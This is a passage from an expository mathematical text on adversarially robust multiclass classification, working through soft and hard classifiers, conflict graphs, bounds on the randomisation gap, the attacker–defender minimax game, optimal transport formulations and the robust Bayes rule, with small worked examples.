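- **Every classifier satisfies the constraints.** Given f, let g_v be the infimum of f_{y_v} over the ball around x_v. If the balls of a conflict e share the point z, then Σ_{v in e} g_v is at most Σ_{v in e} f_{y_v}(z). The classes in e are all different, so this sum is at most one.
- **Every solution of the constraints comes from a classifier.** The construction is the one from the existence proof: let f_i(z) be the largest g_v among the class-i data points within ε of z, or zero if there are none, and give any leftover probability to class 1. As before, the constraints keep the sum of the f_i(z) at or below one, and every data point gets its guarantee.

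The second part uses the largest guarantee rather than the sum, because one label at z can be right for all nearby data points of the same class.

A hard classifier gives each data point v a guarantee g_v of either 0 or 1. Conversely, if every g_v is 0 or 1, the construction gives a hard classifier. The best hard classifier therefore corresponds to the heaviest set of data points in which no two conflict. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on graph theory, identify finding this set as a set packing problem, where the aim is to choose elements of the largest total weight so that each set in a given collection contains at most one chosen element. The program for soft classifiers is the relaxation of this problem, called fractional set packing. The randomisation gap is the difference between the optimal values of the two problems.

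Hard classifiers depend only on which pairs of data points conflict. A larger conflict adds no restriction for them, because any two of its members already conflict. Soft classifiers can be restricted further, as the triangle shows. The pairwise conflicts alone permit g = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), but if the three balls share a point, the entries of g can sum to at most one, so an equal split gives only 1/3 each.

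We can draw the pairs as a graph, with a vertex for each data point and an edge between any two that conflict. A set of vertices with no edges between them is called a stable set, so finding the best hard classifier means finding a stable set of maximum weight. This problem is NP-hard even when all the weights are equal (Grötschel, *Stable Sets in Graphs*, 1988).

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that every graph is the conflict graph of some data, so the hard cases do occur in robust classification. For the max norm, one version of their construction gives each data point its own class and its own coordinate. Each point has a 0 in its own coordinate, 1.8ε in the coordinates of the points it should conflict with, and 2.2ε in all the others. Two points that should conflict are then 1.8ε apart, and any other two are 2.2ε apart. An efficient method for finding the best hard classifier on any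 data set would therefore also solve the stable set problem efficiently. The linear program, by contrast, can be solved in time polynomial in the number of data points and conflicts, so the relaxation makes the problem tractable whenever we can list the conflicts.

For other losses, García Trillos and García Trillos connect the corresponding problem to α-fair packing, which gives up some of the total for a more even division. For the triangle with weights 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 and no common point, the optimal guarantees under the 0-1 loss are (1, 0, 0), so two classes have no guarantee. Under cross-entropy, they are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), because g_1 = 0.6 maximises 0.6 log g_1 + 0.4 log(1 − g_1). Drawing labels from that classifier gives a robust accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the constant rule.

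### Why two classes never produce a gap

With two classes, every edge of the conflict graph joins a class-1 point to a class-2 point, so the graph is bipartite. The linear program therefore always has an optimal solution in which every g_v is 0 or 1.

We can find one by applying the thresholding proof from the last section to data points instead of inputs. We take any optimal g, draw t uniformly from [0, 1], and keep the class-1 points with g_v ≥ t and the class-2 points with g_v > 1 − t. We never keep two conflicting points, because their guarantees would sum to more than one and violate the constraints. Each point is kept with probability g_v, so the kept points do as well as g on average, and some t does at least as well as g.

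Whether a gap can occur depends on the shape of the conflict graph rather than the number of classes. Even with ten classes, there is no gap if the graph is bipartite, because the same argument works with the two groups of vertices in place of the two classes. All conflicts then have at most two members, since three mutually conflicting points cannot be split into two groups without a conflict inside one of them. A graph is bipartite exactly when it has no odd cycle, so every gap requires an odd cycle of conflicts. Neighbours on the cycle must have different classes, so an odd cycle needs at least three classes.

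According to Grötschel, odd cycles are also the smallest graphs on which pairwise constraints fail. Setting every g_v to 1/2 satisfies these constraints, but a stable set on a cycle of 2m + 1 points contains at most m of them. If the points have equal weights and conflict only in pairs, the soft robust accuracy is 1/2 and the hard robust accuracy is m/(2m + 1). The gap is therefore 1/(4m + 2), which is 1/6 for the triangle, 1/10 for a cycle of five and 1/14 for a cycle of seven.

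### Why the norm matters

In the max norm, the triangle gives no gap. A ball in this norm is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, with one interval for each coordinate, so two balls meet exactly when their intervals overlap in every coordinate. If every two of a set of intervals on a line overlap, the largest left end is no greater than the smallest right end, and any point between those two ends lies in all the intervals. Choosing such a point in each coordinate gives a point that all the balls share. Therefore, if the attacker can confuse each pair of three classes, the attacker can also confuse all three at once.

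A cycle of five avoids this, because it contains no three points that all conflict with one another. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues draw one in the plane with Euclidean balls and five classes. Three classes are enough, and so is the max norm. Let ε = 0.5, so that points of different classes conflict if neither coordinate differs by more than 1:

| Data point | Position | Class | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
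| A | (0, 0) | 1 | B, E |
| B | (1, 0.2) | 2 | A, C |
| C | (1.1, 1.2) | 1 | B, D |
| D | (0.1, 1.8) | 2 | C, E |
| E | (−0.5, 0.95) | 3 | D, A |

With equal weights, the best soft classifier gives probability 1/2 to each of the two classes wherever two balls overlap, and its robust accuracy is 1/2. Adding up the five constraints shows that no classifier does better, since each g_v appears in two of them. The best hard classifier protects two of the five points, for a robust accuracy of 2/5. A classifier that always answers 1 achieves this, because it is right on A and C.

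As with the triangle, the gap exists only for some budgets. Below a budget of 0.5, three of the five conflicts disappear and the cycle breaks. At 0.75, B and E begin to conflict. Since both already conflict with A, the three balls share a point. Then g_A + g_B + g_E ≤ 1 and g_C + g_D ≤ 1, so the soft accuracy also falls to 2/5.

On the real line, no finite data set has a gap, however many classes there are. This follows from a different way of drawing hard rules. The construction from the linear program provides an optimal f that is constant on each of finitely many pieces of the line. At each input z, every class i has a stack of height f_i(z), and the heights sum to one. When f_i falls as z moves from left to right, the excess is taken off the top of stack i and put on top of the stacks that grow.

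A thin slice at height u in stack i stays there as long as f_i is at least u. The slices that remain in stack i throughout a ball therefore have a total height equal to the minimum of f_i over that ball. Each slice defines a hard classifier, because it is in exactly one stack at every z. The average robust accuracy of these classifiers equals that of f, so at least one of them does no worse than f. In two or more dimensions, the inputs have no single order in which to move the slices, and a loop such as p12, p13, p23 can make the requirements contradictory.

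### How large the gap can be

Let S be the best soft robust accuracy and H the best hard one, for K classes. Two short derivations limit how far apart they can be, and both hold for any distance and any data, finite or not. The first keeps only the best pair of classes and shows that

H ≥ (2/K) S.

Let f be an optimal soft classifier with robust accuracy S, and let a_i be the part of S that comes from class i. The K parts add up to S, so the two largest, a_i and a_j, add up to at least 2S/K. Consider the rule that assigns label i wherever f_i is at least a cut-off t and label j everywhere else. If t is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the rule classifies a class-i point correctly under attack with probability equal to the infimum of f_i over the point's ball. For a class-j point, the probability is one minus the supremum of f_i, which is at least the infimum of f_j. The average robust accuracy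 over t is therefore at least a_i + a_j, so some cut-off achieves at least a_i + a_j, and hence at least 2S/K.

With two classes, this inequality gives H = S again. With ten, it guarantees only a fifth of the soft accuracy, and it says little when S is close to one. A second inequality covers that case:

1 − H ≤ (2 − 2/K)(1 − S).

To prove it, draw a default class j uniformly from the K classes and a cut-off t uniformly between 1/2 and 1. Give an input label i if f_i is at least t for some i other than j, and otherwise give it label j. Since t is above 1/2, at most one class can pass the cut-off. Consider a data point whose true class has a guarantee of g:

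- If g is at least 1/2, the rule can fail only when the true class is not the default, which has probability 1 − 1/K. It then fails when t exceeds g, which has probability 2(1 − g). The overall probability of failure is (2 − 2/K)(1 − g).
- If g is below 1/2, the rule fails whenever the true class is not the default. When it is the default, the rule can fail only if t is at most 1 − g, which has probability 1 − 2g. The overall probability is at most 1 − 2g/K, which is no more than (2 − 2/K)(1 − g).

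Averaging over the data gives the inequality. This bound improves on the factor of two for choosing the most probable label because the rule here uses a random cut-off and a default class.

Together, the two inequalities show that the gap S − H is at most (1 − 2/K) S and also at most (1 − 2/K)(1 − S). Either S or 1 − S is no more than 1/2, so

S − H ≤ 1/2 − 1/K.

The gap is therefore at most 1/6 with three classes and 0.4 with ten, and it is always below 1/2.

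An example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues attains all three bounds for every K. It has K equally weighted points, each of a different class, with every two exactly 2ε apart in Euclidean distance. Only the midpoint of two points is within ε of both, and different pairs have different midpoints, so all conflicts are between pairs. Setting every g_v to 1/2 is optimal and gives S = 1/2. Since any two points conflict, a hard classifier can protect only one, so H = 1/K. The equilateral triangle is the case K = 3.

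They put the points at (1, 0, ..., 0), (0, 1, 0, ..., 0) and so on. The balls around m of these points share a point exactly when the budget ε is at least √((m − 1)/m). With ten classes, pairs of balls meet at 0.707, triples at 0.816, and all ten at 0.949. When the largest conflicts have m members, the best accuracy a soft classifier can guarantee at every point is 1/m. As the budget grows, the soft accuracy therefore falls in steps from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and eventually 1/10, while the hard accuracy is 1/10 once pairs meet and stays there.

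### Which data sets allow a gap

The triangle and the cycle of five produce a gap for different reasons, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that there are no others. They introduce an intermediate program that treats every group of mutually conflicting points as a conflict, whether or not the balls share a point. If its value is S′, then

S − H = (S − S′) + (S′ − H),

and neither term is negative. In the triangle with equal weights, S is 1/2 while S′ and H are both 1/3, so the whole gap is in the first term. In the cycle of five, S and S′ are both 1/2 and H is 2/5, so the whole gap is in the second.

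The first term can be positive only if some group of points conflict in pairs but have no common point in their balls. This never happens in the max norm. The second term can be positive only if the conflict graph is not perfect. Perfect graphs are those for which, whatever the weights, the intermediate program has an optimal solution with only zeros and ones. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Claude Berge conjectured that a graph is perfect unless it contains one of two structures:

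- an odd hole, which is a cycle of odd length, at least five, with no other edges between its points;
- an odd anti-hole, which has edges exactly where an odd hole has none.

The conjecture was still open when Grötschel surveyed the subject, but Chudnovsky, Robertson, Seymour and Thomas later proved it. A gap in the max norm therefore requires at least five data points.

Anti-holes also occur in the max norm. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give seven points in seven dimensions, each of which conflicts with all but two of the others. At most three points all conflict with one another, so with equal weights the best guarantee is 1/3 for each point, and S = 1/3. A stable set has at most two points, so H = 2/7. The gap is 1/21, which is smaller than the gap for either of the max-norm odd cycles above. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues know of no construction based on anti-holes with a gap close to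 1/2.

By their theorem, a given set of labelled points has a gap for some choice of weights if and only if some mutually conflicting group has no common point or the conflict graph is not perfect. For particular weights, this condition is necessary for a gap but not sufficient. For example, the triangle without a common point meets it whatever the weights, but has no gap if one class has at least half the weight.

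### Gaps close to one half

The example with K equidistant points has only one data point per class and does not work in the max norm. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore also construct data with fewer classes than points and a gap arbitrarily close to 1/2, in the max norm and in every ℓ_p norm with p above 1. The construction needs a conflict graph with no triangles, so that all conflicts are between pairs and a guarantee of 1/2 for every point is possible. Every stable set must also be small, so that hard classifiers do badly.

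They build such graphs with a method that Chung, Cleve and Dagum published in 1993. The method arranges six copies of a triangle-free graph in a ring and keeps the edges inside each copy. It joins two points in neighbouring copies if their originals are joined, and joins each point to its duplicate in the opposite copy. The new graph is also triangle-free. It has six times as many points, but its largest stable set is at most four times as large, so each repetition multiplies the upper bound on the hard accuracy by 2/3.

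Starting from the cycle of five with equal weights, the soft accuracy stays at 1/2. The table below gives the other values, and its last column applies the bound 1/2 − 1/K.

| Repetitions | Data points | Hard accuracy at most | Gap at least | Classes needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.267 | 0.233 | 4 |
| 2 | 180 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,080 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 9 |

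The construction turns the graph into data by placing the points so that two balls meet exactly when their points are joined, and then assigning classes so that joined points always differ. For triangle-free graphs with n points, the number of classes required grows no faster than √(n / log n), so many points can share a class. But a gap within δ of 1/2 still requires at least 1/δ classes.

These examples don't provide a quick test for whether a data set has a gap. Perfect graphs have been recognisable in polynomial time since 2003, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that their necessary condition can also be checked in polynomial time. Computing the gap is harder, because subtracting it from S, which the linear program gives, would yield H, the weight of the heaviest stable set. They prove that deciding whether the gap is at least a given number is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time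 method exists unless P = NP. They conjecture that the same is true of checking any condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a positive gap.

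## The optimal attack and the robust Bayes rule

The linear program in the last section finds the best guarantees that a classifier can give. A second linear program finds the attacker's most damaging way to move the data. Both programs have the same optimal value because they describe the two sides of a zero-sum game.

One player, the defender, chooses a classifier f in F. The attacker chooses new class measures ν = (ν_1, ..., ν_K) and pays the transport cost C(μ, ν). It is easier here to count correct answers than errors, so let

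B(f, ν) = Σ_i ∫ f_i dν_i

be the accuracy of f on the moved data. The defender tries to make B(f, ν) + C(μ, ν) large, and the attacker tries to make it small. With a fixed budget ε, the cost is zero for attacks within the budget and infinite for all others, so the attacker simply looks for the allowed attack that leaves the lowest accuracy.

### Why the order of play does not matter

In the definition of adversarial risk, the defender moves first and the attacker sees f. If the attacker has to move first, the defender can fit f to the attack, which can only help:

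max_f min_ν [B(f, ν) + C(μ, ν)] ≤ min_ν max_f [B(f, ν) + C(μ, ν)].

Against a known f, the attacker can move each data point to a single worst place and gains nothing by splitting its mass. An attacker who moves first may need to split it. Meunier and colleagues show this with their example on the real line, where the defender can only mix the two rules f and g. If the attacker always moves the middle point to 1, where only g mislabels it, the defender can use f alone and has a risk of 1/2. If the attacker instead moves half of the middle mass to 1 and half to −1, the risk is 3/4 for every mixture.

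The two sides of the inequality are equal when the attacker may split mass and the defender may use any soft classifier. The proof is short when there are finitely many inputs and the budget is fixed. In that case, there are finitely many unsplit attacks T_1, ..., T_M, each of which sends each data point to a single input within its reach. Every split attack is a weighted average of these. For each soft classifier f, let a(f) be the vector of its accuracies against T_1, ..., T_M. The smallest entry is the robust accuracy of f.

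Suppose that for every split attack, some classifier has accuracy at least v against it. We need a single classifier f for which every entry of a(f) is at least v.

- Accuracy is linear in f and F is convex, so the vectors a(f) form a convex set. This set is also closed and bounded.
- If no a(f) had all its entries at or above v, this set would not meet the set of vectors b whose entries are all at least v. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane would separate them. In other words, there would be weights w_1, ..., w_M with Σ_m w_m a_m(f) < Σ_m w_m b_m for every f and every such b.
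- None of the weights could be negative, because the entries of b can be as large as we like. We can therefore scale the weights to sum to one. Taking b = (v, ..., v) then gives Σ_m w_m a_m(f) < v for every f.
- These weights define a split attack against which no classifier reaches v, which contradicts the assumption.

The second step fails for hard classifiers because their accuracy vectors do not form a convex set. An average of several vectors may have every entry above v even when none of the vectors does. The game may then have no equilibrium, as in the last section's example of three points that conflict in pairs. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no hard classifier can guarantee an accuracy above 0.40, but against any attack fixed in advance, some hard classifier has an accuracy of at least 0.50.

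When inputs vary continuously, there is no finite list of unsplit attacks, so García Trillos and colleagues use Sion's minimax theorem, a more general result of the same kind, for bounded costs that change gradually with distance. They then extend the result to the fixed-budget cost by approximating that cost from below, as in the existence proof. Meunier and colleagues prove that the distributions within the attacker's budget form a convex and compact set, so the attacker's options do not obstruct the argument.

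### The attacker's problem as a covering problem

Since the order of play does not affect the value, we can let the attacker move first and work out the defender's reply. Once ν is fixed, the defender has an ordinary classification problem on the moved data. The best reply is the Bayes classifier for ν, which chooses the class with the most mass at each location. With finitely many inputs, its accuracy is

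Σ_z max_i ν_i({z}).

This sum is the total mass of the measure λ that has mass max_i ν_i({z}) at each z. It is the smallest measure that covers all the class measures, meaning that λ(S) ≥ ν_i(S) for every set S and every class i. The same description works for continuous data, where the density of λ at each location is the largest of the class densities. For any f in F,

Σ_i ∫ f_i dν_i ≤ Σ_i ∫ f_i dλ = λ(X),

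because the f_i sum to one. The two sides are equal when f gives positive probability only to classes with the most mass at each location.

In the three-input example from the start, the attacker can swap a and b but cannot change c. Suppose the attacker moves everything at b to a.

| Input | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
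| c | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The attack reduces the mass of the covering measure from 0.61 to 0.46. We already know a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.46, so this attack is optimal.

In general, the attacker chooses the moved data to make the mass of the cover plus the cost of transport as small as possible:

minimise λ(X) + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i), subject to λ ≥ ν_i for every class i.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. The ordinary Wasserstein barycentre problem looks for one distribution that is as close as possible to several given distributions, much as a centre of gravity is close to several points. All the given distributions have the same total mass, and each must turn into the barycentre exactly. Here the class masses can differ, and each moved class only has to fit underneath λ. The smaller λ is, the more the classes overlap and the less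 information the defender has to tell them apart. García Trillos and colleagues note that we recover the ordinary problem if the classes have equal masses and we multiply λ(X) by a factor that grows without limit, because the classes must then overlap completely.

Moving data doesn't change class frequencies, so a rule that always gives the most frequent label has the same accuracy under any attack. λ(X) therefore can't be smaller than the largest class frequency. In the table, the largest class frequency is 0.40, but the attacker can't push the accuracy that low because c is out of reach.

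The transport term matters when moving mass has a nonzero cost. In an earlier example, each of the two classes had half of the data, all at a single input, and moving between the two inputs cost 1/2 per unit of mass. If the attacker moves all of class 2 onto class 1, the cover has mass 1/2 and the move costs 1/4. The total is 3/4, which corresponds to the attacker's optimal score of 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 found earlier.

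### Sorting the data into groups

The cover λ tells us how much the defender gets right, but not which data points the attacker should bring together. To find out, we can cut λ into layers. At a in the table, the class masses are 0.35, 0.26 and 0.14:

- The bottom layer has height 0.14 and contains all three classes.
- The next layer has height 0.12 and contains classes 1 and 2.
- The top layer has height 0.09 and contains only class 1.

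The heights add up to 0.35, the mass of λ at a. Every class in a layer contributes the same amount of mass to it, so we can match that mass in groups with one data point from each class. García Trillos and colleagues cut λ this way at every location. For each non-empty set A of classes, this gives a part λ_A, which consists of the layers that contain exactly the classes in A.

The attacker can now forget about λ and choose the groups directly. For each A, let π_A be a measure on tuples with one input from each class in A, which records how much of each group to form. The cheapest way of bringing the inputs x_i of a group together costs

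c_A = inf_{x′} Σ_{i in A} c(x_i, x′),

as in the constraints of the existence proof. Each unit of a group also adds one unit to λ, so the problem becomes

minimise Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where, for every class i, the inputs of class i used in all the groups must add up to μ_i. This is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, because each π_A couples up to K distributions instead of the usual two.

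For finite data and a fixed budget, a group can meet only if it is a conflict, and meeting is then free. Let m_e be the mass that the attacker takes from each member of conflict e, where a single data point again counts as a conflict. The problem is the linear program

minimise Σ_e m_e, subject to m_e ≥ 0 and Σ_{e containing v} m_e = w_v for every data point v.

It is the dual of the program for the guarantees g_v. For any allowed guarantees and any allowed groups,

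Σ_v w_v g_v = Σ_e m_e Σ_{v in e} g_v ≤ Σ_e m_e,

because the guarantees in a conflict sum to at most one. Linear programming duality implies that the two sides are equal at the optimum. This can happen only if the guarantees sum to exactly one in every group that the attacker uses.

If the attacker groups k data points and takes mass m from each, the group contains km of the data. The defender classifies m of this correctly, so the attacker causes (k − 1)m errors. Larger groups produce more errors per unit of data (1/2 for a pair and 2/3 for a triple), but García Trillos and colleagues warn that forming the largest possible groups is not always optimal, because it can leave other data points without partners.

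For example, suppose the attacker can move three central data points, one from each of three classes, to a common point. Each central point can also be moved together with one outlier of a different class, and the outliers can't be combined with any other points. Each of the six points has weight 1/6. If the attacker brings the three central points together, the three outliers remain alone, and the defender's best accuracy is 1/6 + 3/6 = 2/3. Pairing each central point with its outlier lowers this to 3/6 = 1/2. No attack can lower it further, because the defender can always classify the three outliers correctly.

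### Why groups have at most K points

The attacker never needs two data points of the same class in a group. One label would be right for both, so the second would not cause an extra error. A group therefore needs at most K members, however large the data set is.

This also limits where the attacker has to send the data. García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal attack can send each group to a point that minimises the group's total transport cost. With a fixed budget, this can be any point that all members of the group can reach. If class i has n_i data points, there are at most

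(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1) ... (n_K + 1) − 1

groups, and one destination for each is enough. With three classes of ten data points each, 1,330 destinations suffice, even though the attacker could move each point to infinitely many places. In practice the optimal attack may need far fewer.

The grouping problem has a separate unknown π_A for each of the 2^K − 1 sets of classes, while standard algorithms for multimarginal transport solve for a single coupling with K fixed marginals. García Trillos and colleagues put the problem in this form by adding a blank element to the data. Each tuple has K places, and each place holds either a labelled data point or a blank. In every place, the blank has probability 1/2, and the data points share the other 1/2 in proportion to their weights. The cost of a tuple is the optimal robust accuracy (plus any transport cost) for a small data set in which each non-blank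 entry has mass 1/K. The lowest average cost is half the optimal value of the original problem.

We can check this with two conflicting points of different classes and weights 0.6 and 0.4. The best coupling gives probability 0.4 to tuples that contain both points, 0.2 to tuples with the heavier point and a blank, and 0.4 to the tuple with two blanks. The costs of these tuples are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the average cost is 0.3. Doubling it gives 0.6, the accuracy of always choosing the more frequent class. García Trillos and colleagues show that the blank is unnecessary with two classes, because a data point without a partner can be coupled with itself.

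### The optimal attack on three points

Return to the three points whose balls overlap in pairs but have no common point, with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Let p12 be a point where the balls of classes 1 and 2 overlap, and define p13 and p23 in the same way. The largest groups are pairs. If the attacker leaves no data point alone, the masses m12, m13 and m23 taken for the three pairs must satisfy

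m12 + m13 = 0.40, m12 + m23 = 0.35, m13 + m23 = 0.25.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2 m12 = 0.50, so m12 = 0.25. Then m13 = 0.15 and m23 = 0.10.

| Location | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| p13 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| p23 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At p12, any classifier f correctly classifies a probability mass of 0.25 (f_1 + f_2), which is at most 0.25. The same argument applies at the other two locations, so no classifier has an accuracy above 0.50 against this attack. The soft classifier from the last section guarantees 0.50 against every attack, so the attack and the classifier are both optimal.

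The attacker has to balance the classes exactly. The larger of two masses s and t is (s + t)/2 + |s − t|/2, so if all the data sits in the three overlaps, the defender's accuracy is 1/2 plus half the total imbalance. Only these amounts remove the imbalance, because the three equations have only one solution.

The attacker also has to split every data point. Without splitting, an attacker who moves first does best by sending classes 1 and 2 to the same place and leaving class 3 alone, which allows an accuracy of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Randomising therefore lets an attacker who moves first lower the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.50, and lets a defender who moves first raise it from 0.40 to 0.50.

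With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, class 1 outweighs the other two classes combined, so the three equations would give m23 = −0.10, which is impossible. The attacker instead pairs all of class 2 with 0.25 of class 1 at p12, pairs all of class 3 with 0.15 of class 1 at p13, and leaves the remaining 0.20 of class 1 where it is. The cover has mass 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.60. Always predicting class 1 achieves this accuracy against every attack, so it is optimal.

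In this case, using p23 would hurt the attacker. If a small mass η of class 2 and an equal mass of class 3 move there, they no longer match any of class 1. The defender still correctly classifies all 0.60 of class 1, plus η at p23. The balls overlap just as before, so García Trillos and colleagues stress that an optimal attack depends on the class weights as well as on the positions of the data.

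### The robust Bayes rule

The attacker's program tells us how to group the data, and its dual provides the guarantees g_v. For finite data and a fixed budget, they give an explicit optimal classifier, a robust Bayes rule:

f_i(x) = the largest g_v among the class-i data points within ε of x, or zero if there are none.

Any leftover probability can go to any class. The last section used this construction to turn guarantees into a classifier. The values sum to at most one because data points of different classes within ε of x are in conflict. Each data point keeps its guarantee because the maximum includes that point wherever the attacker moves it.

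The accuracy of this rule under any attack is at least Σ_v w_v g_v, which equals the optimal value V. Let f* be the rule and ν* an optimal attack within the budget. Then, for every classifier f and every allowed attack ν,

B(f, ν*) ≤ V ≤ B(f*, ν).

The first inequality holds because the cover of ν* has mass V, and the second because of the guarantees. Setting f = f* and ν = ν* shows that f* has accuracy exactly V against ν*, so the two form a saddle point. This also gives a simple way to check a proposed classifier and attack. If the classifier's guaranteed accuracy equals the mass of the attack's cover, both are optimal.

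For the three points, the optimal attack alone determines the guarantees. With weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the attack uses all three pairs, so the guarantees in each pair sum to one and must all be 1/2. With weights 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the attack leaves some of class 1 unpaired, so g_1 = 1 and the other two guarantees are zero.

### General costs and a correction

For a general cost, the rule is the formula from the existence proof,

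f_i(x′) = max{ 0, sup_x (g_i(x) − c(x, x′)) },

where x ranges over the support of class i, the smallest closed set that contains all its mass. A data point now influences every location that the attacker can afford to send it to, and its influence decreases as the cost rises. The proof that the values sum to at most one is similar. If A is the set of classes with positive values at x′, the sum is at most

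1 + c_A − Σ_{i in A} c(x_i, x′)

for suitable data points x_i (up to an arbitrarily small error), and c_A is by definition no larger than the sum being subtracted.

In the example with two inputs and a penalty of 1/2, the constraint is g_1 + g_2 ≤ 3/2. Guarantees of 3/4 for both points are optimal. The formula gives each class probability 3/4 at its own input and 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 at the other. This is the soft classifier we compared with hard ones in the section on two classes.

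The journal version of the paper by García Trillos and colleagues had a small error in this formula. It took the maximum of g_i(x) and zero inside the supremum and then subtracted the cost, so the result could be negative. With a fixed budget, f_i(x′) would be minus infinity wherever no data point of class i was within reach. In a later version, they moved the maximum outside the supremum, which makes every value non-negative and does not affect the proof that the values sum to at most one.

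### How it differs from the ordinary Bayes rule

Without an attacker, data points conflict only when they share an input but have different labels. The program then assigns a guarantee of one to the most probable class at each input, unless there is a tie, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bayes rule.

With an attacker, the label at one location can depend on data much farther away than the budget. Suppose data from two classes lies on the real line and the budget is 1.

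| Position | Class | Data points at first | Data points later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 6 | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The robust rule cannot protect the data at two neighbouring positions at once. At first, the best choice is to protect the data at 0 and 4, which keeps 55 of the 100 points correct, so the rule gives position 1 the label 1. After twenty more points of class 2 appear at 6, the best choice is to protect the data at 2 and 6, which keeps 65 of the 120 points correct. The label at position 1 changes to 2, although the new data is five times the budget away. The ordinary Bayes rule does not change its label at any of the four data positions.

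The two rules can still be close. The boundary of the robust rule is within ε of the boundary of the Bayes rule in all of Frank's worked examples on the real line except the pair of Gaussian classes with the same mean.

### Optimal against one attack is not enough

Since f* is a best reply to ν*, the robust Bayes rule is also an ordinary Bayes rule for the attacked data. However, a Bayes classifier computed from the optimally attacked data can be far from robust, because a good attack creates ties.

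For the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each of the three overlaps contains equal masses of two classes, so any division of the probability between those two classes is optimal against ν*. One example is the hard rule from the last section that assigns class 1 where balls 1 and 2 overlap, class 2 where balls 2 and 3 overlap, and class 3 where balls 1 and 3 overlap. Its accuracy against ν* is 0.50, the same as the robust Bayes rule's, but its robust accuracy is zero. Only an even division throughout the overlaps guarantees every data point a probability of 1/2 of being classified correctly.

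The best hard rule, which always predicts 1, fails the first test. It correctly classifies a mass of 0.25 at p12, 0.15 at p13 and 0 at p23, so its accuracy against ν* is only 0.40.

The same problem arises at locations where the attack leaves no data. In the three-input example, the optimal attack moved everything at b to a. The Bayes classifier for the original data gives b the label 2. It has the optimal accuracy of 0.46 against that attack because b is empty after the attack, but its robust accuracy is only 0.11. The robust Bayes rule has to give b the label 1, even though the attacked data provides no evidence about b.

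García Trillos and colleagues suggest using the optimal attack to generate training examples for neural networks. These examples show where the classes overlap under attack, but if they stay fixed during training, a network can have low error on them without being robust. The attack has to adapt to the classifier, or the training has to include the guarantees as well.

The attacker faces the same difficulty. With weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the rule that always predicts class 1 has an accuracy of 0.60 whatever the attacker does to the data. Leaving the data unchanged is therefore a best reply to this rule, but it is a poor choice for an attacker who moves first, because the defender could then label everything correctly.

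### What the optimum leaves open

Robust Bayes rules are often not unique. If two points with equal weights and different classes conflict, guarantees of t and 1 − t are optimal for every t between 0 and 1. Since the adversarial risk is convex, any average of two optimal rules is also optimal. Optimal attacks can differ too. For example, the attacker can move conflicting points to any location where their balls overlap, and can move an isolated data point anywhere in its ball.

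Every optimal classifier forms a saddle point with every optimal attack. If f is an optimal classifier and ν an optimal attack, the accuracy of f against ν is at least V because f is optimal, and at most V because ν is optimal. A robust Bayes rule must therefore be Bayes-optimal for every optimal attack, which can rule out classifiers that are Bayes-optimal for only some of them.

The attacker cannot move any data point to a location farther than ε from all the data, so the classifier's output there does not affect its adversarial risk. The formula gives every class zero at such a location, leaving all the probability unassigned. The adversarial problem does not determine how to label these locations, which matters if new inputs appear there.

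The formula also doesn't fully determine the rule inside the balls, and the choice there can affect accuracy on unperturbed data. In the equilateral triangle with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each data point lies outside the overlaps. At each of these points, the formula assigns probability 1/2 to the point's own class and leaves the other 1/2 unassigned. If class 1 receives everything left over, the accuracy on unperturbed data is 0.40 + 0.35/2 + 0.25/2 = 0.70. If the rule instead assigns the part of each ball outside the overlaps entirely to that ball's own class, as in the solution of García Trillos and colleagues, this accuracy is 1. Both rules have a robust accuracy of 0.50, so a sensible defender would choose the second.

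With continuous data, we might also prefer a rule with smooth boundaries between classes. For two classes in Euclidean space, an optimal rule with smooth boundaries always exists. With more classes, every optimal rule may be soft, so smoothness refers to the boundaries of the regions where f_i exceeds a given level. García Trillos and colleagues leave open when at least one optimal rule has smooth boundaries in this sense.

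## Computing the optimal risk on data

Solving either the attacker's or the defender's program gives the optimal risk on a finite data set. Both programs require a list of the conflicts, and there can be up to (n + 1)^K − 1 conflicts when each of the K classes has n data points.

### When the relaxed problem is tractable

A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, so it is easy to solve only if it is not too large. If the number of classes is fixed, the number of conflicts is at most polynomial in n, so we can find the best soft classifier in polynomial time. The same is true for any number of classes if the inputs have a fixed dimension p. The balls around N data points then divide the space into on the order of N^p regions, and all the points in a region lie in the same balls. We can therefore write the program with one probability vector per region instead of listing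 the conflicts.

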